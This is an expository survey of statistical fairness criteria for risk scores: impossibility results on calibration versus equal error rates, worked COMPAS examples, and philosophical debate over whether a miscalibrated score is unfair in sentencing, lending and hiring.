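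If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. The only nontrivial exception is a rating with no false positives. If women's high ratings had been as reliable as men's, with a predictive value of 63.5%, and women's false negative rate had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have been 19.4%, compared with 32.4% for men.

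COMPAS has similar predictive values for Black and white defendants (63.0% and 59.1%) but very different error rates. Among people with no new charge, it gave a high rating to 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among people with a new charge, it gave a low rating to 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants.

Chouldechova works out how a gap in false positive rates would affect sentences under a simple rule that gives the minimum sentence for a low rating and the maximum for a high one. Among people who don't reoffend, the groups' average sentences would differ by that gap times the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the maximum were two years longer than the minimum, Black defendants who don't reoffend would get sentences about five months longer on average than white defendants who don't.

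### Equalising predictive values for men and women

The pattern is reversed for sex. Men and women have almost the same error rates, but their predictive values differ by 12 points. Among all defendants together, 61.4% of those rated high had a new charge and 68.8% of those rated low did not. Downey calculated that giving both sexes these predictive values would require lowering the threshold from the usual 4 to about 3.4 for men and raising it to about 6.8 for women.

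| | Threshold | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, as rated | 4 | 63.5% | 32.4% | 37.1% |
| Women, as rated | 4 | 51.3% | 32.1% | 39.2% |
| Men, equal predictive values | 3.4 | 61.4% | 39.1% | 31.0% |
| Women, equal predictive values | 6.8 | 61.4% | 9.1% | 74.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the women who went on to face a new charge would have a low rating, compared with less than a third of the men who did. The share of women with a high rating would fall from 42% to about 15%. The scores are whole numbers, so a court that wanted exactly these thresholds would have to use a lottery to decide the ratings of men with a score of 4 and women with a score of 7.

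These thresholds are further apart than calibration alone would suggest. Women with a given score reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower, so using the same risk threshold for both would require score thresholds about two points apart. Equalizing predictive values requires a difference of 3.4 points. Benger and Ligett note that a single risk threshold can leave predictive values unequal even if the scores are people's true probabilities.

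### Calibration leaves room for one error constraint

Since calibration within groups rules out balance for both classes, one compromise is to keep calibration and balance only one class. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration*, work out when this is possible. They define a group's generalised false positive rate as the average score among members without the outcome, and its generalised false negative rate as the average of 1 minus the score among members with the outcome. In a calibrated group with base rate $b$, the false negative rate is $(1-b)/b$ times the false positive rate, so raising one raises the other.

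Their method takes the group with the lower error and withholds information from some of its members. A lottery picks a fraction of the group, and those people get the group's base rate in place of their own score. The scores remain calibrated, because people who get the base rate have the outcome at the base rate. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| | Base rate | False positives, before | False negatives, before | False positives, after | False negatives, after |
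|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Group 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Giving everyone in group 2 a score of 0.4 would raise the group's generalised false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.40, so the lottery must give that score to half of them to bring the rate to 0.30. The false negative rates were equal before the repair but are now 15 points apart, and nobody in group 1 is better off.

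Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can do better if the original scores are the best available. They also consider making a weighted sum of the two errors equal across groups, and show that making two different sums equal again requires perfect prediction. They find both the harm to one group and the use of a lottery troubling, and suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal errors.

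Sometimes a calibrated predictor can't satisfy even one equal-error constraint. A constant score gives the highest error that calibration allows, so the method fails if one group's error already exceeds the error the other group would have under a constant score. Pleiss and colleagues found that this happens with COMPAS by race, and the two ratings are enough to confirm it. With scores calibrated separately by race, Black defendants without a new charge have an average score of 47.5%. The average for white defendants without a new charge can't exceed their group's base rate, 39.4%, so the false positive rates can't match. The false negative rates can't match either, because the rate is 55.3% for white defendants and can't exceed 48.6% for Black defendants.

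In their other two experiments, a solution existed. When they predicted high incomes, they could equalise false negatives for men and women, but this widened the gap in false positives. When they predicted heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, they counted a missed case three times as much as a false alarm. The two age groups' weighted errors were nearly equal to begin with, so little had to change, although the groups still had different mixtures of errors.

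### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by applying the two criteria to different things. They require calibration of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions that follow from them at a fixed cutoff. Suppose a rule gives a high rating to 80% of the people with the outcome and 20% of the people without it, in both groups. Give each person the outcome rate for their own group and rating:

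| | Base rate | Score, high rating | Score, low rating | Average score without the outcome | Average score with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Group 2 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

These scores are calibrated within both groups, and a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone reproduces the ratings and their equal error rates. The last two columns show that the scores are still unbalanced, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues requires. The scores are also consistent with Chouldechova's formula, because the predictive values differ between the groups (0.80 and 0.73).

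The method works for a given cutoff if some rule with equal error rates has, in every group, an outcome rate at or above the cutoff among people with high ratings and below it among people with low ratings. A cutoff of 0.75 would be too high for the rule in the example, because the outcome rate among people with high ratings in group 2 is only 0.73. More informative features make more rules available, which makes a solution easier to find.

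Reich and Vijaykumar applied this to COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54 and removed the differences in error rates by race while keeping the scores calibrated. This result is consistent with the failure Pleiss and colleagues report, because they tried to equalise average scores, which is harder than equalising error rates at one cutoff.

A second test used a national survey to predict who would be able to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills. An imagined lender approves people with a score above about 0.9. The two groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school.

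| Scores | Approved among people who could pay, more educated | Approved among people who could pay, less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All features, calibrated with equal approval | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Leaving out the sensitive features was worst for the lender and for both groups. The method in the second row also has drawbacks. It requires each person's group membership, and it may assign some scores by lottery. If the lender changed its cutoff, error rates could become unequal again, so it would have to recalculate the scores.

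### How the partition result differs

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. A predictor can then always be calibrated within groups, if no other fairness criterion is required, by giving each person the outcome rate for their features as a score. The assumption does not make the model less general, because the features can include or reveal group membership.

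This assumption fails in the partition problem because the only feature is the original score, and people from different groups with the same score have different outcome rates. If the developer adds group membership to the features, the assumption holds again, and recalibrating by group solves the problem. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues then applies to the recalibrated scores, which is why women's and men's scores ended up about 10 points apart among people with the same outcome.

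A developer who fails to find a suitable partition can still look for better features, or use group membership if the law allows it. By contrast, if the base rates differ and the outcome is uncertain, no data or method will achieve both calibration within groups and balance for both classes, and somebody has to decide how much of each to give up.

The simplest partition result is a case of an older incompatibility. Matsui Smola and Smola review three criteria: sufficiency, independence (the scores have the same distribution in each group) and separation (the scores have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome). When base rates differ, no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. Proposition 5.4 of Okati and colleagues assumes independence, since each group's share of the people is the same at every level, and merging levels preserves independence. This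 argument doesn't cover the result for a falling share, because there the groups have different score distributions.

| Result | What can't hold together | What it applies to | When the conflict disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Calibration within groups and balance for both classes | Any score | Equal base rates or perfect prediction |
| Chouldechova | Equal predictive values and equal rates of both errors | Any yes-or-no rating | Equal base rates or no false positives |
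| Pleiss and colleagues | Calibration within groups and equality on two different error costs | Any score, even one that uses group membership | Equal base rates or perfect prediction |
| Independence and sufficiency | The same distribution of scores and the same meaning of each score | Any score | Equal base rates |
| Partition results | Calibration within groups alone | Group-blind merging of one score's levels | Gaps that cancel, use of group membership or better features |

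### An accounting identity

The theorems say that some unfairness must remain when base rates differ. Elzayn and Goldin calculate how much, for any score that is calibrated overall. Let $Z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. Their identity adds up two quantities:

$$M = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(1-s_i)\, g_i \qquad\qquad B = \sum_{c=0,1} P(Y=c)\; v_c(1-v_c)\, h_c$$

$M$ is the net miscalibration. At score level $i$, $s_i$ is women's share and $g_i$ is their outcome rate minus men's. $B$ is the net imbalance. Among people with outcome $c$, $v_c$ is women's share and $h_c$ is their average score minus men's. The identity is

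$$M + B = L(S)\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

where $L(S)$ is the score's mean squared error. The last factor is the difference between women's share of the people with the outcome and their share of the people without it.

The proof uses the law of total covariance. If we sort people into categories, the covariance of two quantities is the average covariance inside the categories plus the covariance of the category averages.

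1. Sort people by score. Inside level $i$, the covariance of $Y$ and $Z$ is $s_i(1-s_i)g_i$, so the first part is $M$. Overall calibration makes the average outcome at each level equal to the score, so the second part is $\mathrm{Cov}(S,Z)$. Hence $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) = M + \mathrm{Cov}(S,Z)$.
2. Sort people by outcome. The same law gives $\mathrm{Cov}(S,Z) = B + \mathrm{Var}(Y)(m_1-m_0)(v_1-v_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are now the average scores of everyone with and without the outcome.
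3. Since $Y$ is 0 or 1, $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z) = \mathrm{Var}(Y)(v_1-v_0)$. Combining the three equations gives $M + B = \bigl(\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(Y)(m_1-m_0)\bigr)(v_1-v_0)$.
4. For a score that is calibrated overall, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)(m_1-m_0) = \mathrm{Cov}(S,Y) = \mathrm{Var}(S)$, and the mean squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(S)$. This gives the identity.

The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows immediately. If every gap on the left is zero, either the mean squared error is zero or the groups have equal base rates.

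### The identity applied to COMPAS

The table applies the identity to ProPublica's uncorrected counts, with each rating's overall outcome rate as its score. The comparison by race includes only Black and white defendants, with $Z = 1$ for Black defendants.

| | Mean squared error | Difference in group share | Net miscalibration | Net imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, two ratings | 0.2250 | −0.0732 | −0.0160 | −0.0005 | −0.0165 |
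| Sex, scores recalibrated by sex | 0.2233 | −0.0732 | 0 | −0.0163 | −0.0163 |
| Sex, one score for everyone | 0.2476 | −0.0732 | −0.0181 | 0 | −0.0181 |
| Race, two ratings | 0.2262 | +0.1163 | +0.0116 | +0.0147 | +0.0263 |

When COMPAS scores are compared by sex, miscalibration makes up about 97% of the combined total of miscalibration and imbalance. COMPAS comes close to balance between men and women, but it does so with scores that mean different things for each sex. Recalibrating by sex turns nearly all of the miscalibration into imbalance and reduces the total by less than 1%, because the scores become only slightly more accurate. Merging the two ratings increases the total.

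We can see from the first step of the proof why the merge makes the miscalibration worse. Merging leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)$ unchanged, so miscalibration changes only if the difference between the groups' average scores changes. When the lower group's share falls as scores rise, merging can bring those averages closer together but not further apart. The scores then reflect less of the difference in base rates, and the rest is miscalibration.

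With defendants grouped by race, 56% of the total is imbalance and 44% is miscalibration. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race on its ten-point scale, but reducing the ten scores to two ratings probably creates some of the miscalibration, because Black defendants generally have higher scores and those rated low are likely to be nearer the top of that category.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four data sets, including COMPAS by race. As they gave their models more features, the error fell and the total moved towards zero. When they applied standard methods for making predictions fairer, reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and the total often rose because the predictions became less accurate. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements when the outcome is yes or no.

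That conclusion holds for the net total, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel. In the earlier example with ten scores, the net miscalibration is zero even though every score is wrong for both groups. The identity helps show where unfairness goes after a change to a score, but a small total doesn't mean that people are getting accurate scores.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2025) offers a way to choose the mixture. For each group, it constructs three versions of the scores, one calibrated within groups and one balanced for each of the two classes. The user sets a weight for each version, and the method moves the group's scores to the weighted compromise. When applied to COMPAS scores with people grouped by sex, the method changed the ratings only of people who scored 5. With all the weight on calibration, women who scored 5 moved to the low category and men who scored 5 stayed in the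 high one. The paper recommends abandoning the model because it predicts so poorly that adjusting it achieves little.

### Outcomes that are not yes or no

Many scores predict an amount, such as the cost of a patient's care. Elzayn and Goldin show that the conflict can disappear for such scores. In their example, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the predictor's only input is whether the outcome is above or below one half. It scores people in the upper half 0.75 and people in the lower half 0.25. Group 1 makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half, group membership is independent of the outcome.

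The average outcome is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in the other group, and the scores are far from perfect. Yet people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome have the same score in both groups. This would be impossible with a yes-or-no outcome. It is possible here because the predictor captures the only fact about the outcome that is related to group membership, and all of its errors concern differences unrelated to group membership.

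In the general form of the identity, the right side is the covariance between the group's share at each outcome and the average prediction error at that outcome. This covariance can be zero even when the errors are large. A more accurate score can also have a larger total, so accuracy and fairness are less closely related.

The exception looks narrow, however. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if one group's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome and the average score never changes by more than the outcome does. In the example, the average score jumps by 0.5 when the outcome crosses one half, which breaks the second condition. Most predictors pull their estimates towards the average and have no such jump. If a group's share of patients also rises steadily with the cost of care, a hospital that predicts cost will face much the same trade-off as a court.

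### No finite list of criteria is enough

According to the classical theorems, certain fairness criteria can't all be met at once. Matsui Smola and Smola instead prove that meeting no finite list of criteria is enough to certify fairness. Each of their basic criteria compares the average of some function of people's features between two groups, such as the fraction of people above a threshold. If the groups' data differ at all, a predictor can meet every criterion on the list and still violate one that isn't on it.

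Suppose half of group A have a score of 0.4 and half have 0.6, while in group B half have 0.2 and half have 0.8. Both groups have an average score of 0.5, and half the members of each are above 0.5. An auditor who compares only the averages and the shares above 0.5 will find no difference. But a threshold of 0.7 selects half of group B and nobody from group A. Adding that threshold to the audit reveals this difference, but some other pair of groups will pass the longer audit and still differ. Equal base rates don't prevent this problem, although they do prevent the conflicts in the classical theorems.

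The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness. A violated criterion might compare something that no one has a reason to care about. The approximate version is also weak for realistic lists. It says that if a calibrated score meets the best $m$ criteria for separation, its average distance from the outcome in each group is at most

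$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m+1}\;|b - b'|}$$

In the COMPAS data, the base rates of women and men differ by 11.6 points. For these groups, this limit is above 1 until the list has 74 criteria. With a shorter list it rules nothing out, because no score can be further than 1 from the outcome. In the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, just two exact equalities imply perfect prediction.

A finite list of checks can also be complete when the question is narrow enough. With ten score levels and two groups, there are at most 20 outcome rates, one for each group at each level, so an auditor with enough data can fully check calibration within those groups. These checks would not cover other groups or differences among people with the same score.

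## Is a score that means different things in different groups unfair?

An audit can show that a score is not calibrated within groups. Philosophers disagree about the moral question of whether using such a score wrongs anyone.

The practical argument that such a score is unfair concerns the decisions people make with it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if two groups have different outcome rates at the same score, the decision-maker has "a clear incentive to treat them differently". For example, 51% of women with a high COMPAS rating faced a new charge, compared with 64% of men. A judge who knows this has a reason to discount the rating for women, while one who doesn't will detain some women on weaker grounds than men. Elzayn and Goldin describe such decisions as systematically less justified for one group, and they treat the unfairness as a matter of degree, so a gap of two points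 is less serious than a gap of twenty.

This tells us what a rational decision-maker would do, but it takes a further argument to show that the score is unfair.

### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a predictor that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates, since those criteria can't be necessary for fairness. In the paper's example, each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes to room A or room B, also at random. The predictor uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other predictor could do better.

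| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score, people with heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people with tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including both kinds of balance, even though the rooms have equal base rates. It satisfies only calibration within groups, which it can't violate here because a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room.

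One example that doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness doesn't show that fairness requires it. Hedden argues for the requirement briefly, on the grounds that if the same score corresponds to different probabilities in different groups, using it seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. But Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and adds that fairness may require no more than sufficiency.

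One reply is that a group-blind score is miscalibrated because it does not treat people differently by group. In Hedden's variation on the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. If the rooms are equally full, a predictor that ignores the rooms can only give everyone 0.2. This is the smallest case of a group with the lower rate at every score, and because there is only one score, there is nothing to merge. Hedden would let the predictor use the rooms. Someone who thinks fairness means ignoring group membership would not, and the example can't settle which of them is right.

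*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply whose main claim is that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden concedes that rooms, unlike race and sex, are not a basis of oppression and do not influence which coin a person gets. A single counterexample is still enough to show that equal error rates are not required everywhere, but it leaves open whether courts, for example, should require them.

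### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not a form of unfairness. Suppose a teacher grades two sections of a course in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. In each section, 20% of the teacher's Bs are mistakes.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
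| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as those in section 1. Long replies that the teacher would have graded the same paper in the same way in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other one. The general argument has three premises:

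1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to prefer belonging to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness because of it.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

Long thinks miscalibration is different. Suppose that 80% of white defendants with a score of 8 would be rearrested, but only 60% of Black defendants with that score, and that a court detains everyone who scores 8 or more. A Black defendant with an 8 then has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, twice that of a white defendant with the same score. This amounts to using accurate scores and openly setting a lower threshold for Black defendants, which would plainly be unfair. Long assumes that needless detention is equally bad for both groups. If it harms one group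 more, separate thresholds may be right, but because of that harm and not because of the base rates.

### The argument from ordinary hiring

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we already accept miscalibration when no algorithm is involved. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee correctly classifies 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, among both men and women.

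| | Rated qualified | Of these, qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 194 | 162 (84%) |
| Women | 66 | 18 (27%) |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers applications that are identical except for the name. This method would detect no bias in this committee, although the same rating means very different things for men and women. The committee resembles the noisy test described earlier, which measured ability the same way in both groups, although outcome rates at the same score differed between them.

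Lippert-Rasmussen finds three claims tempting, but they can't all be true:

- Miscalibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect.
- Miscalibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

To support the first claim, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines that the committee gives every man five extra points. The men it rates as qualified might still be qualified more often than the women it rates as qualified. If fairness required calibration, men could then complain of bias against them while having an advantage over equally qualified women. To support the second claim, he looks for a relevant difference between the cases and finds none. If a committee and a computer program reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be odd to call only the program unfair. The cases also don't differ because detention is a harm and a job is a benefit, since one can describe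 release as a benefit too. He concedes that this only puts the burden of proof on those who think the cases differ.

He therefore rejects the third claim, but only for miscalibration that reflects different base rates. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* sets the same limit. He doesn't conclude that courts should equalise error rates, because public safety and political legitimacy matter too.

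The best reply is that tests with matched applications detect only one kind of unfairness, the different treatment of identical applications. The ratings' fairness to qualified women also depends on the employer's ignorance or restraint. Suppose the employer has 26 jobs and fills them by lottery from the 260 people rated qualified. On average, 18 of those hired will be qualified. An employer who keeps records will notice that choosing only from the men raises this to about 22, and the 18 qualified women on the list will then have no chance. Lippert-Rasmussen can stipulate that the employer doesn't know the base rates, but a real employer may find out. Even so, this doesn't show that the ratings were unfair to begin with.

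Lippert-Rasmussen also uses Long's argument to object to calibration. Suppose an unqualified man whom the committee rejected complains that more of the women it approved than of the men are unqualified. The committee would have been just as likely to reject him if he had been a woman with the same application, so miscalibration gives him no reason to prefer the other group either.

Much of the disagreement comes from what we hold fixed when we imagine a person in the other group:

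| What stays the same | What fairness then requires |
|---|---|
| The person's record | A score that ignores group membership |
| The person's risk | Scores that mean the same in each group, and one threshold |
| What the person goes on to do | Equal error rates |

Long holds the paper fixed when dismissing Filbert's complaint, but the case for calibration depends on holding risk fixed. A woman with a COMPAS score of 7 has no reason to wish she were a man with the same record, who would also get a 7, but she does have a reason to wish she were a man with the same risk, who would probably get a 5. A defender of calibration therefore has to explain why risk should be held fixed. One good reason is that the court is trying to measure risk, and the record is only evidence of it. What a person will go on to do matters even more, but the court can't know that when it decides.

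### Two cases with opposite answers

Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the score. They use Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. In the cases they consider, its crucial condition is that the practice makes members of a socially important group worse off than others.

In the first case, a website tells people how likely they are to enjoy a film. Its scores are accurate for women but 0.2 too high for men, up to the maximum of 1. Watching a film is worth 1 to someone who enjoys it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of enjoying it is $p$, watching is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so people should watch when $p$ is above 0.5. If these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, accurate scores are worth an average of 0.25 per film. Men who follow their scores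 will also watch films that they have only a 30% to 50% chance of enjoying, which lowers their average to 0.21. The inflated scores make men worse off, so the website discriminates against them.

Equal error rates would not prevent this. Men and women might make the same number of bad choices, but if the men's bad choices have a 10% chance of success and the women's have a 40% chance, a man loses 0.8 on average from each one and a woman loses 0.2. Miscalibration is harmless only when it never moves a score across the viewer's threshold. This is unlikely to hold for everyone, because thresholds depend on what else people could do, and someone with a good book at home has a higher threshold for going out to a film.

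In the second case, a judge keeps people in prison if they are rated at high risk of reoffending. Men and women have different base rates but the same error rates, so a high rating implies a different chance of reoffending for each sex. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended, and none otherwise. They conclude that the average harm is the same for men and women and that the judge doesn't discriminate.

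They consider the objection that the finer scores behind the ratings may be calibrated, which would make this a poor example of a miscalibrated score. They reply that the rating decides who stays in prison, so the rating is what matters to the prisoners.

Equal error rates equalise the average harm among people who would not reoffend, but the average over a whole group also depends on the share of such people in it. The two COMPAS ratings have similar false positive rates for women and men, about 32%. If a court had detained everyone with a high rating, the detained people who had no new charge would have made up 20.6% of all women and 17.1% of all men. Women are therefore worse off when the harm is averaged over all defendants. Loi and Heitz can avoid this result by comparing only people who would not reoffend, but that choice already favours equal error rates.

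They are still right on the broader point that an example in which miscalibration harms one group doesn't show that it always does. They also limit their claim to one definition of discrimination, and a practice that isn't discriminatory under that definition could be wrong for other reasons.

### Calibration can hide discrimination

Even if fairness requires calibration within groups, it must require more. A bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood can be calibrated within groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if Black applicants mostly live where defaults are common, the bank can discriminate by using these scores to turn nearly all of them away. The method resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

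Here is an example with made-up numbers. People with a good credit history default 4% of the time and people with a poor one 24% of the time. In the north of a city, 800 white and 200 Black people apply, and 80% of each group have a good history. In the south, 200 white and 800 Black people apply, and 50% of each group have a good history. The neighbourhood scores are 8% in the north and 14% in the south, and the bank lends to anyone whose score is 10% or less.

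| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit history | 740 | 560 |
| Get a loan under the neighbourhood score | 800 | 200 |
| Good history but no loan | 100 (14%) | 400 (71%) |

A score based on credit history would be calibrated within both groups too. With that score, the bank would make 1,300 loans instead of 1,000, and defaults would fall from 80 to 52. The bank gives up profit to discriminate, and a calibration audit would not detect the discrimination.

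Merging score levels throws away information in a similar way. In the four-level example, the merged scores of 0.25 and 0.65 are calibrated within both groups, while the original scores are not. Suppose a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 60%. Under the original scores, it detains the 500 people at the top level, of whom 140 would not have reoffended. Under the merged scores, it detains 800, of whom 280 would not have reoffended. The additional 300 people have an average risk of only 53%, below the court's threshold. They come from both groups, and making the scores calibrated within each group does not help them.

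Coarse ratings can also hide unequal thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that categories such as "high risk" can be calibrated within groups because their boundaries differ between groups. A court that uses these categories will detain some members of one group and release equally risky members of another.

Long accepts that calibration is not sufficient, since people can also complain that a procedure exposes them to more error than necessary. An audit should therefore compare a calibrated score with the most accurate score that the same data can support. This comparison would have revealed the missing credit histories in the bank's case.

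### Which groups count?

A different objection starts from the fact that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group. Those groups include the people who have the outcome, who must all score 1, and the people who don't, who must all score 0.

Someone therefore has to say which groups matter, and Hu connects this choice to the reference class problem, an old puzzle about which of the many groups a person belongs to gives the right probability for that person. In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8, and the outcome rate among people with that score depends on how we classify her:

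| People with a score of 8 | Outcome rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Defenders of calibration often say it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone, but Hu replies that this would be true only if race or age were the right classification for each person. If we knew the right classification, we could look up each person's rate and would not need calibration for reassurance.

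A defender of calibration can still claim that, on average, white people with a score of 8 have the outcome as often as Black people with that score. Hu accepts this but thinks it offers little comfort to an individual. A defender might also agree with Hedden that calibration protects people from being treated unfairly because they belong to a particular group. Hu answers that a predictor combines many features, so a statistic can't show that a person's score is wrong because they belong to one group. Hu is right about statistics alone, but researchers can also investigate causes, as they did when they traced the error in a cancer score to incomplete family histories.

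The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes counting only socially significant groups. Hu discusses one of his cases, in which an insurer scores drivers by their credit rating and each combination of age and credit has the same number of drivers.

| Credit | Score | Accident rate, young drivers | Accident rate, old drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

The score is miscalibrated by age, but Eva considers it fair because the differences offset each other and neither age group does better overall. Merging the two levels into a single score of 3.75% would make it calibrated in both age groups, since each has that accident rate. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit, who is safer than a young driver with the same score, gains nothing from the leniency shown to old drivers with bad credit. The same objection applies to every merge that relies on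 such differences cancelling out.

Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration shows what a score means for an individual, but a known gap between groups can still be harmful. A court that knows women reoffend less often than men with the same score could use that evidence, whether or not sex is the ideal classification. The choice of groups has to rest on reasons outside the statistics, such as a history of mistreatment, as it does for any other criterion that compares groups.

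### When one group's rate is lower at every score

If group L has a lower outcome rate than group H at every score, a shared score overstates L's rate and understates H's, with these effects:

| A high score brings | Effect on L | Effect on H |
|---|---|---|
| Detention | The court detains some people whose risk is below its threshold | The court releases some people whose risk is above it |
| A job | Some people get jobs ahead of better candidates | Some people lose jobs to weaker candidates |
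| Medical help | Some people get help ahead of sicker patients | Some people go without help they need more |

Only people close to the threshold are affected, since for everyone else a corrected score would lead to the same decision.

The case for scoring women and men separately in detention decisions is strong. Women reoffend about as often as men who score roughly two points lower on the COMPAS scale. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that sorting accurate risk estimates into ten categories can shift a group by one point at most, so the categories alone can't explain this gap. If a court detained everyone with a score of 6 or more, it would detain women with a 7 and release men with a 5 who were just as likely to reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues, Hedden and Long all give reasons to correct this. Lippert-Rasmussen's exception probably covers the gap, because the error rates are nearly equal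 and the base rates differ. But he argues only that such a gap is not unfair, which gives the court no reason to keep detaining the lower-risk women.

In hiring, the same correction hurts the group with the lower rate. In Lippert-Rasmussen's example, a single score for everyone rated qualified would be 69%, while separate scores would be 84% for men and 27% for women. An employer who wanted at least an even chance of hiring a qualified person would then reject all the women, including the 18 who are qualified. Those 18 would be harmed by the discrimination that kept other women from gaining experience. A correction might be unfair when it adds to an earlier injustice. Separate scores for women would then be acceptable in court but not in hiring. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions a view of this kind but is sceptical of it. US law forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex.

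The health-care score is a clearer case of unfairness. Its error came from predicting cost instead of need, so Lippert-Rasmussen's exception for different base rates doesn't apply. Predicting a better target could correct most of the error without separate scores for each group.

Hedden suggests also looking for remedies outside the predictor, such as changing how institutions act on its scores. For example, the hiring committee could assess the 260 people on its list a second time. If the second assessment were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, 98% of the men and 77% of the women who passed both would be qualified. The gap would shrink from 56 percentage points to 21 without anyone considering an applicant's sex, although the committee would lose a tenth of the qualified people on its list.
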